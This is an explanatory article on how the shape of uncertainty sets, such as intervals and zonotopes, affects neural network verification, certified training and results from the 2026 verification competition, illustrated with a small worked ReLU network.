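# How the shape of uncertainty sets affects neural network verification claims

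## The verification question and the sets it involves

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and other systems. In testing, the more familiar alternative, engineers check the network's outputs only on the inputs they run. A network that passes thousands of tests can still fail on an image that differs from a tested one by a change too small to see.

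Longer testing still leaves most possible inputs untried. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, give the arithmetic for MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Even if every pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, therefore computes with whole sets of inputs. It stores each set as a short description, such as a lower and an upper limit on each pixel, and passes that description through the network.

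Such sets are often called uncertainty sets. The term comes from robust optimisation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) explains that in this field, a planner who does not know a problem's data exactly assumes only that they lie in some set, and looks for a solution that works for every member of it. The sets come in several shapes. Boxes limit each coordinate separately, zonotopes are linear images of cubes, polytopes are bounded bodies with flat sides, and ellipsoids are stretched balls. The shape affects how long a proof takes and which true statements a verifier can prove.

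### Networks, regions and answers

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each entry, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. An entry together with its function is called a neuron. Most verification methods assume that the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on all inputs that produce the same pattern of signs at the neurons. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise affine.

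Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification question in a form that most of the field shares. Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and Y for the set of allowed outputs. The question is whether

x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

The set X is the input region, and the reachable set, f(X), is the exact set of outputs the network can produce from X. The question is whether f(X) lies inside Y. For an image classifier, X commonly contains every image in which each pixel is within some small ε of the same pixel in a given image, and Y contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score. A proof then shows that the classifier is robust around that one image. For ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, X is a range of flight situations, each described by five numbers, and Y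 restricts the advice.

A verifier can answer that the property holds, that it is violated, or that the result is unknown. A useful "violated" answer comes with a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y, which anybody can check by running the network once. A "holds" answer has no such quick check. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, they accept the reported violation if and only if the tool that reported it provides a valid counterexample. Requiring tools to provide a checkable proof when they answer "holds" remains a longer-term goal.

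### A network small enough to solve by hand

Singh and colleagues explain their method on a toy network, and its first layers make a convenient test case for any shape of set. There are two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [-1, 1]. The input region is therefore a square with sides of length 2. Two neurons and one output follow:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2 over the input region. Because each can take either sign, both neurons are *unstable*. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles. On each triangle, y is a single affine function.

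| Sign of z1 | Sign of z2 | Part of the square | Formula for y | Values of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | right | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| positive | negative | top | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| negative | positive | bottom | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| negative | negative | left | 0 | 0 |

The output y never falls below 0 or rises above 2. It equals 0 on the left triangle and 2 along the right edge, where x1 = 1. Since y changes continuously with the inputs, it also takes every value in between, so the reachable set is exactly the interval [0, 2].

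The upper limit is 2. Each of the two ReLU terms can reach 2 by itself, but they cannot both reach it at once, because the absolute values of z1 and z2 add up to at most 2 throughout the square. For example, z1 equals 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then z2 is 0. A method that does not account for this link between the two neurons will overestimate y.

Two claims about this network are useful for comparing methods. The first, that y is at most 2.5, is true with a margin of 0.5. The second, that y is at most 1.9, is false. Inputs that violate the second claim form a strip along the right edge, where x1 exceeds 0.95, and two slivers next to the right-hand corners. The strip has area 0.1 and the slivers together have area 0.0025, out of a total area of 4, so about 2.6% of uniformly drawn inputs violate it.

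### Proof by enclosure

The table above lists every combination of signs, an approach that does not scale. As Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, exact computation has to follow two paths per unstable neuron. With n neurons, there can be up to 2^n combinations, and even the ACAS Xu networks, which count as small, have 300 neurons each.

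Most verifiers instead compute an enclosure, a set E that contains the whole reachable set f(X) and usually more. If E lies inside Y, then f(X) does too. The verifier can check directly whether E lies inside Y because E has a simple shape.

When E extends outside Y, the claim is neither proved nor disproved, because the part outside Y may contain a real output of the network or consist entirely of surplus. For the toy network, the method of Singh and colleagues yields the enclosure [0, 3]. This interval extends beyond both 2.5 and 1.9, so it proves neither the true claim nor the false one, and it cannot be used to tell them apart. A tighter enclosure of [0, 2.3] would prove that y is at most 2.5. No enclosure can prove that y is at most 1.9, since every enclosure must contain the value 2, which the network outputs at x1 = 1, x2 = 0. This counterexample disproves the claim. Several competition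 tools search for a counterexample first and compute enclosures only if they find none.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question it receives. A method that relies on true enclosures is sound. It is usually incomplete because the enclosure's excess over the reachable set, called its *conservatism*, leaves some true properties unproved. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, define completeness as the ability to give exact bounds on the output in all cases. For claims such as "y is at most c", the two definitions are nearly equivalent, since an exact upper bound settles the claim for every c.

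Liu and colleagues note that a solver may return "violated" whenever its computed set extends outside Y, even if the property holds. Without a counterexample, that result means only that the solver has not proved the property.

A verification method that is sound on paper can also have an unsound implementation. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and minus 150 for an incorrect answer. Despite this penalty, eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition had at least one answer in the main track that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One new tool accounted for 955 of these answers, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. A false "holds" on a difficult instance may go unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. Two of the benchmarks are meant to catch such errors. One turns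 logical formulas with known answers into 100 small networks, and the other includes counterexamples that its designers deliberately made hard for standard search methods to find.

### The price of an exact answer

Exact verification is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can settle every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove this hardness even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for any input region with a nonempty interior. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer and not from the region. Choosing a simpler shape for X therefore does not remove it.

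This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical instances are easier. The strongest tool in the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track within their time limits. Participants vote on what goes into that track, though. Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran a less selective experiment with the same tool on six image classifiers that developers had trained specifically for provable robustness, using 10,000 test images for each and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The tool left 2,994 of the 60,000 questions unanswered, or about 5%. For one of the wider networks, the share was 14%.

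A method that has to be fast on every instance can stay sound, but its enclosures will sometimes be too loose to prove a true claim. Alternatively, it can give up proof and draw conclusions from samples. Shrinking the input region often makes verification easier too, but a proof then covers only the smaller region.

### Three jobs for a set

A single verification project may use sets of the same shape, such as boxes, in different roles. One set describes the inputs that the claim is about, another encloses what the network computes, and a third may summarise sampled outputs. An error in a set's size has a different effect in each role.

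People choose the input region, and the choice is often a compromise. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) uses small boxes around test points because the ideal set, all "reasonable" inputs, is difficult to define. The choice varies widely among benchmarks in the 2026 competition. One benchmark covers the entire bounded state space of a control system. Another generates many rewordings of a sentence, converts them to lists of numbers and uses the smallest box that contains them all. A third considers camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

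If the input region is too small, a proof can be correct but irrelevant. Suppose an engineer restricts both inputs of the toy network to [-0.9, 0.9]. The output then never exceeds 1.8, and a verifier can correctly prove that y is at most 1.9. The proof does not cover the right edge of the original square, where y equals 2. If the network receives such inputs in use, the proof does not apply to them, and the verifier's output does not show this. Whoever cites the result, perhaps in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), has to notice the gap.

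Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found this gap in a standard MNIST setting, where verifiable regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images. They illustrate the cause with a test image of the digit 1 whose nearest neighbour among the training images was also a 1. Changing that training image by at most 0.2 per pixel was enough to make the network answer 8, and the test image was further away than that. A better verifier would not have helped, because any region that set the same limit on every pixel's change and was large enough to include the test image would also include the misclassified one.

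An input region can also be so large that it contains inputs that never occur in practice, and the network's behaviour on those inputs can make the property false. Even a very small enlargement can matter. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that widening the region this way changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample just outside the original region, and the rules could count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie strictly within the stated input region.

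An enclosure that is too large makes the proof fail, which wastes computing time and may lose a useful result, but it gives no false assurance. The user can see the failure because the verifier returns "unknown", and can then try a tighter shape or split the region into parts. If a bug or rounding errors make the set too small, it leaves out values it must contain and is not an enclosure, so a "holds" result that depends on it is worthless.

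By default, sampling underestimates the range of a network's outputs, which can make a false claim look true. Every sampled value is a real output, so the smallest interval around the sample lies inside the true range, and the sample can easily miss the extremes. SobolBox, a competition tool that treats the network as a black box, samples inputs and then uses optimisation to push the outputs towards their extremes. It returns "holds" if the resulting bounds stay within the allowed set, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the toy network, there is about a 7% chance that 100 uniformly drawn inputs all miss the violating strip. The largest sampled output is then at most 1.9, so the false claim looks true.

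Statistical methods can use samples to support a probabilistic claim. A *conformal set* is a set that an analyst calibrates on samples so that it contains a new sample with a stated probability. The verification tool NNV includes this option because it scales better to large networks and inputs, and its developers state that the guarantee is only probabilistic. For uniformly drawn inputs to the toy network, y is at most 1.9 with a probability of more than 97%. A claim that this probability is at least 95% is therefore correct, but the claim that y is at most 1.9 for every input is still false.

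## Intervals

A box consists of one interval, a lower and an upper limit, for each coordinate, so describing the possible outputs of a 500-neuron layer takes only 1,000 numbers. Interval arithmetic provides the rules for calculating with these limits, and engineers also use it to track rounding and measurement errors. Applying it to a neural network one layer at a time is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

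### Passing a box through the network

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the box that enters an affine layer by its centre c, the list of midpoints, and its radius r, the list of half-widths. If the layer has weight matrix W and bias b, the box that leaves it has

centre W·c + b

radius |W|·r

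where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The centre moves just as an ordinary input would. The radius needs absolute values because each input may shift in whichever direction changes the result most. For a single affine layer, these limits are exact for each neuron.

The verifier next converts the centre and radius back into a lower and an upper limit and applies the ReLU to each. Since the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the results are the smallest and largest outputs over that interval. The same method works for any increasing function, such as the sigmoid.

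In the toy network, the input square has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Both rows of |W| are (1, 1), so z1 and z2 each get centre 0 and radius 2.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | [-2, 2] each | [-2, 2] each |
| ReLU(z1) and ReLU(z2) | [0, 2] each | [0, 2] each |
| y | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |

The upper bound of 4 is twice the true maximum. The true claim that y is at most 2.5 therefore goes unproved.

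Each layer requires two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|, so the whole method takes about as much computation as running the network on two ordinary inputs. No other common method takes much less. A careful implementation also rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so that rounding errors cannot leave a real output outside the box.

### The dependency problem

Every row of the table is exact except the last, because the box does not represent the dependence between the two neurons. The corner where both neurons equal 2 would require x1 = 2, which is outside the input region. The pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce fill a diamond of area 8, while the box around it has area 16.

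Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide when a quantity enters a calculation more than once. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns [-1, 1]. Mathematicians call this the dependency problem. It does not arise in a continuous formula that uses each variable only once, but a network uses its variables repeatedly, since each input feeds many neurons and each of those feeds many more.

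In the toy network, x2 enters z1 with weight 1 and z2 with weight −1. On the right triangle, where both neurons are active, these contributions cancel, so y equals 2·x1. The radius formula uses absolute values, so it adds the two contributions instead. The resulting bound of 4 includes 2 from x1 and a spurious 2 from x2.

The surplus tends to grow with the depth of the network and the size of the input region. Cutting the square into four horizontal strips and bounding each separately would lower the bound to 2.5 and prove the claim, but it would take four times as much computation. Verifiers automate this splitting with a method called branch and bound. In a control loop, where outputs return as inputs, boxes can grow from one step to the next, which is called the wrapping effect.

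Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of the problem without extra computation. A robustness claim compares the scores of two classes. Suppose that a neuron h lies in [0, 2] and that the scores are h + 1 and h. Their separate bounds are [1, 3] and [0, 2], which overlap, so they don't prove that the first score is higher. If the verifier first subtracts one formula from the other, h cancels and the difference is exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the final affine layer with the claim before they compute bounds for that layer.

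### Different networks for the same function

How much precision interval propagation loses depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute the same function, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For the input interval [0, 1], interval propagation returns [0, 1.5] on one network and the exact range, [0, 1], on the other.

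The toy network allows a similar change. Add one neuron after y and output

y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y)

This formula caps values at 2. Since y never exceeds 2 on the square, the new network computes the same function there as the old one. Interval propagation now gives [-2, 2] for 2 − y, [0, 2] after the ReLU and [0, 2] for y′, which is exact. The proof covers only the new network. To transfer it to the old one, an engineer would have to show that the two agree on the square, which requires already knowing that y is at most 2.

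Baader and colleagues use this kind of clipping to prove that, for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in that set are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f. Since a single point is a box of zero width, the network also approximates f itself to within δ.

The construction divides f horizontally into slices, each at most δ/2 high. For each slice, a subnetwork adds up small bumps placed on a grid and clips the sum at 1, so that it outputs 0 where f lies well below the slice and 1 where f lies well above it. The clipping limits the error of interval propagation on each slice to the slice's height. Errors can occur in at most four slices, two near the minimum of f on the box and two near the maximum, so the computed lower and upper bounds are each off by at most δ.

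*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem from ReLU to a broad class of neuron functions that it calls squashable.

The theorem implies that for any trained network, there is another that is about as accurate and that intervals can certify about as well as a complete verifier could certify the original. If training does not find it, either the architecture was too small or the optimisation failed. However, the theorem does not show how to find such a network or how large it must be. The proof uses a grid over the inputs, and even two points per axis give 2^3072 points for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, so nobody could build the network this way.

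### Why the tolerance matters

The theorem would be false without the allowed error of δ, because no ReLU network can compute |x| with interval bounds that are exact on every interval [-t, t].

Suppose that a ReLU network computed |x| and that interval analysis gave its exact bounds on every interval [-t, t]. The upper bound would be t, and the output would reach it at both ends. A weighted sum reaches its interval bound only where every term reaches its own, so each neuron that contributes to the output must equal the same one of its interval bounds at both t and −t. The same then holds for the neurons that feed it, back to the first layer. (A neuron that outputs 0 at both ends for every small t contributes nothing near 0 and can be ignored.) But a first-layer neuron computes w·x + b, which has different values at t and −t unless w is 0. Every contributing neuron would therefore have to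 be constant near 0, so the network could not compute |x|.

This is consistent with the approximation theorem. With δ = 0.1, the theorem requires only that bounds be within 0.1 of the true ones. On the interval [-0.01, 0.01], where |x| ranges from 0 to 0.01, the answer [-0.1, 0.11] satisfies this requirement despite being 21 times as wide as the true range. A smaller δ requires a different network, usually a larger one, and no single network works for every δ. The approximate result is often enough for verification, because a claim that holds with some margin, as "at most 2.5" does, needs only a network whose bounds are accurate to within that margin.

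### Training a network for its bounds

Certified training looks for such networks by making the bounds part of what the training process optimises. In the version of Gowal and colleagues, each step computes the ordinary scores for a training image and also the interval bounds for all images within ε of it. From these bounds it assembles a worst case, in which the correct class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. If the correct class still wins, the classifier is provably robust around that image. The quantity to minimise is

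κ · (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case scores)

where the loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The interval bounds are themselves a formula in the weights, so the usual gradient methods apply. At the start of training the bounds are very loose and the worst-case term would swamp everything else. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then slowly lower κ, typically to 1/2, and raise ε to its target.

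Gowal and colleagues tested interval training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8. Interval training reduced the share of test images left misclassified or unproved to 67.96%, from 78.22% with the best earlier method. *Certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, thus rose from about 22% to 32%. For the final count, they used an exact solver instead of intervals, with a limit of ten minutes per image. They counted an image as unproved if neither the solver nor a fallback that needed less computation settled it.

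Training can make the bounds tight by arranging the weights so that contributions seldom cancel, since intervals cannot represent cancellation. But networks use cancellation to compute complicated functions with few neurons, so avoiding it will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

If loose bounds can train a network, tighter ones ought to do it better, because they penalise the network less for errors it would never make. Experiments have mostly gone the other way. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training with tighter relaxations, such as linear ones, has consistently given worse results than training with intervals. (A relaxation replaces a neuron's exact behaviour by a larger set that is easier to handle.)

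Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and others, who attribute the paradox to the optimisation. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and needs the loss to respond smoothly. Interval bounds consist of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so a small change in a weight never makes them jump. Some tighter methods use one of several straight lines at each unstable neuron, and a tiny change in a weight can switch the line and shift the bound abruptly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) likewise credits the success of the loosest relaxations to their smoothness and continuity. A separate study by Mao and others, which Melis and colleagues also cite, found that interval-based training, unlike the alternatives, makes a network's interval bounds tighter relative to its true range.

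Later work weakens the paradox without removing it. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) describes a training method that uses zonotopes, which are tighter than boxes, and directly penalises the size of the output enclosure. The resulting networks are competitive with those of other robust training methods, and fast verification algorithms are enough to check them. How training uses a shape may therefore matter as much as the shape.

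Some older comparisons of training methods evidently measured how well researchers had tuned each method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned several methods with the same automated search and compared the full range of trade-offs that each could reach between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better settings raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter linear relaxation for the last stage of the bound, by nearly 6 percentage points over the best published result. Neither CROWN-IBP nor plain IBP, however, matched newer methods that combine intervals with attacks. At 8/255, both were among the best methods for users who put standard accuracy first.

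### Combining bounds with attacks

These newer methods start from adversarial training, in which a search looks for the most damaging input within ε and the network then trains on it. The search may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true worst case, whereas intervals supply an upper bound. A method called MTL-IBP simply mixes them:

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss)

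Another, SABR, applies intervals only to a smaller box around the damaging input. Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst case, but this doesn't invalidate the certificate, which depends only on a verifier's separate check of the finished network.

The weight α controls how strongly training favours tight intervals. Melis and colleagues varied it on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Favouring tight intervals too strongly thus reduces even the number of images that a verifier can certify, because the network misclassifies more of them.

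Two recent methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to match the teacher's internal features, and in AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, it learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. Melis and colleagues compare the methods on CIFAR-10 as follows, in percent.

| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
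|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At the smaller radius, the combined methods beat plain IBP by a wide margin on both measures. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of all the ReLU networks are within 0.6 points of each other, and the best is less than 4 points above the 2018 result. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better at 8/255. Its architecture guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does.

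Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use for the final score. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every method did worse. Each certificate remains valid, but the published averages overstate how well the networks would do on new images.

### Six current networks

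The six robustly trained classifiers in Kaulen's experiment are MTL-IBP networks. The 2026 competition also uses them in a benchmark called "Challenging Certified Training". CNN-7 is a seven-layer image classifier that most papers in this field use, and the wide version has more neurons per layer. Ladner and colleagues report each network's accuracies and its number of timeouts on 10,000 test images.

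| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

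The ordinary CNN-7 beats every method in the previous table on both measures at 2/255, although its training loss is older than CC-Dist and AD-CERT.

The 2,994 timeouts make some of these comparisons uncertain. A timed-out image counts as uncertified even if the network is robust around it. At 2/255, the true share of robust images could be from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide network and from 66.04% to 72.62% for the ordinary one. The wide network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, timeouts are rare, and more computing time could raise either network's certified accuracy by at most about 1.3 points.

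Longer time limits help little in ranking training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, the best trade-offs stayed the same, and total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify.

### The price in accuracy

AD-CERT trains a student network that is easier to certify than its teacher but less accurate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher classifies 73.55% of the test images correctly, and 41.99% remain correct under a strong standard set of attacks. Its certified accuracy is close to zero, since a leading verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student has the same architecture and classifies 53.69% correctly. Under the attacks, 36.69% remain correct, and the verifier certifies 35.84%.

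For fewer than 1% of the images, the attack on the student fails but the verifier cannot prove robustness, so a better verifier could certify very few more. However, the student's standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower than its teacher's. Someone who needs proofs gains a great deal, but a classifier that is wrong on nearly half of ordinary images is unsuitable for most purposes, however robust it is on the rest.

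The drawbacks of intervals can be much smaller on simpler tasks. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as the difference of two subnetworks with no negative weights. Neither subnetwork's output can decrease when an input grows, so each reaches its minimum and maximum at opposite corners of the input box. Two ordinary passes, one at each corner, are therefore enough to bound the whole network's output.

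The size of the interval again depends on how the network divides up the function. For a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, one division yields [-2, 2] and a better one [-1, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the width can never be smaller than the total distance the function travels up and down, which is 2 in this example. Training that penalised the width came within 0.5% of this kind of limit. On two small models of physical systems, a pendulum and a set of tanks, the share of variation that the networks explained was less than one percentage point lower than for ordinary networks. These tasks have only a few inputs and fairly smooth outputs, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on images.

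## Zonotopes

A zonotope can represent links between neurons that a box leaves out. It has a centre c and a list of line segments g1, …, gm, its generators, and it contains every point of the form

c + e1·g1 + e2·g2 + … + em·gm

where each number ei may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. These numbers, the noise symbols, range over a cube with m dimensions, and the zonotope is a linear image of that cube, much like a shadow. In the plane it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. A box is a zonotope whose generators all point along the axes. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, which becomes a handicap at the ReLU.

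Each coordinate of the zonotope formula has the form used in affine arithmetic, an older method for tracking errors through a calculation. Affine arithmetic writes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols, and quantities that share a symbol depend on one another. This removes the dependency problem in x − x. If x is written as 0.5 + 0.5·e1, the e1 terms cancel and the answer is exactly 0.

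### Affine layers without loss

An affine layer with weights W and bias b turns the centre c into W·c + b and each generator g into W·g. The new zonotope is exactly the set of points that the layer can produce from the old one. Interval propagation takes absolute values at every layer, but a verifier using zonotopes takes them only when it needs a particular neuron's bounds. Those bounds are the neuron's centre plus or minus the sum of its coefficients' absolute values. By then, contributions that share a symbol have already cancelled or added up.

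In the toy network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. The possible values of (z1, z2) form exactly the diamond of area 8.

Zonotopes also help verify claims that compare two outputs. Merging such a claim with the last layer lets intervals cancel only what the outputs share in that layer, while zonotopes can also cancel noise symbols from any earlier layer. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an example from the PyRAT verifier. For y0 = 3·e1 + 2·e2 − 2 and y1 = e1 + 2·e2, the separate ranges overlap, but y0 − y1 is 2·e1 − 2, which is never positive, so y0 ≤ y1 holds.

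### The ReLU step

A stable neuron causes no loss of precision, because its ReLU either leaves the affine form unchanged or replaces it with zero. For an unstable neuron z with bounds l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU bends at zero, so no affine form can represent it exactly. Verifiers usually enclose the graph between two parallel lines, which the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives in detail.

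Let the lower line be λ·z, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. It touches the graph at the origin and never rises above it. The upper line has to clear both ends of the graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u), so it must run at least −λ·l and at least (1 − λ)·u above the lower one. The first of these gaps grows with λ and the second shrinks. The best slope makes them equal:

λ = u / (u − l)

gap = −u·l / (u − l)

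With μ equal to half the gap, the verifier replaces the neuron's output by

λ·z + μ + μ·e_new

The term λ·z keeps all the old symbols, μ shifts the centre up, and the new symbol covers every height between the two lines. This approximation is sound, but it treats the error as independent of z, although z determines it.

The two lines and the limits l and u bound a parallelogram of area −u·l. This is twice the area of the smallest convex set that contains the graph, which is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No zonotope can match the triangle, because every zonotope has a centre of symmetry and a triangle does not.

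Both unstable neurons of the toy network have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5.

| Quantity | Affine form | Range |
|---|---|---|
| z1 | e1 + e2 | [-2, 2] |
| z2 | e1 − e2 | [-2, 2] |
| ReLU(z1) | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3 | [-1, 2] |
| ReLU(z2) | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4 | [-1, 2] |
| y | 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4 | [-1, 3] |

The symbol e2 cancels in the last row, as x2 does in the real network on the right triangle. The remaining surplus comes from e3 and e4.

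Smaller input regions reduce the error, but more slowly for ReLU than for smooth functions. For a sigmoid, halving the width of the input range cuts the gap between the lines to about a quarter. For a ReLU with bounds −h and h, the gap is h/2, so halving the range only halves the gap. Splitting a region is still worthwhile because it can make neurons stable, and a stable ReLU neuron has no gap.

### Better above, worse below

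The upper bound of 3 improves on the interval bound of 4, but the lower bound of −1 is worse than the interval bound of 0, even though a sum of two ReLU outputs cannot be negative. Every unstable neuron also gets a negative lower bound, because the ReLU step gives it the range from λ·l to u. Its upper bound matches the interval's.

Zonotopes are more expressive than boxes because they include every box and many other shapes. However, the zonotope a verifier computes does not always lie inside the box it would have computed. On the toy network, for example, neither [-1, 3] nor [0, 4] contains the other.

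Every real output lies in both sets, so it also lies in their intersection, [0, 3]. PyRAT therefore runs a box alongside its other sets by default. Lemesle and colleagues explain that the box adds little computation and that its ReLU step is exact for a single neuron.

The intersection can also help in later layers. Suppose the network applied another ReLU to y. From the range [-1, 3] alone, a verifier would treat this neuron as unstable and add another error symbol. The box shows that y is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and needs no new symbol. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) uses box limits in this way when choosing the slope and error of each neuron, but describes the gains from plain interval boxes as very minor. On the toy network, the intersection still does not prove that y is at most 2.5, since it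 only narrows the range to [0, 3].

### Generator growth and order reduction

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) notes that each unstable ReLU neuron adds one generator and stable ones add none. A sigmoid neuron always adds one. In their work on set-based training, Koller and colleagues bound the total by the number of inputs plus the number of neurons. For a 784-pixel image and four hidden layers of 500 neurons, that allows up to 2,784 generators. Describing the last hidden layer could then take about 1.4 million numbers, compared with 1,000 for a box. The verifier multiplies each generator by the weight matrix of every subsequent layer, so bounding the output for one image can take as much computation as running the network on thousands of images.

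That is still practical for small networks. Koller and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to check 10,000 MNIST images on a six-layer network, with one zonotope pass per image. How many images a single pass can certify depends heavily on how the network was trained. On networks they had trained with zonotopes, it certified 95.9% of the images on average at a radius of 0.1. On networks trained only against attacks, it certified none, although 98.4% of the images withstood the attacks used in the test.

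A verifier can limit the growth in the number of generators by replacing many of them with fewer, a step known as order reduction. The simplest version replaces a group of generators with the smallest box around the set they span, which needs at most d generators in a layer of d neurons. The resulting zonotope contains the original, so the method stays sound, but the reduction discards the dependencies between neurons that the replaced generators represented.

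In the toy network, reducing the diamond of (z1, z2) to a box yields the square with z1 and z2 each in [-2, 2]. The ReLU steps then give y a range of [-2, 4], which is looser than the range from plain intervals. But merging e3 and e4 in the final formula loses no precision, because both affect only y and a single symbol with coefficient 1 covers the same range.

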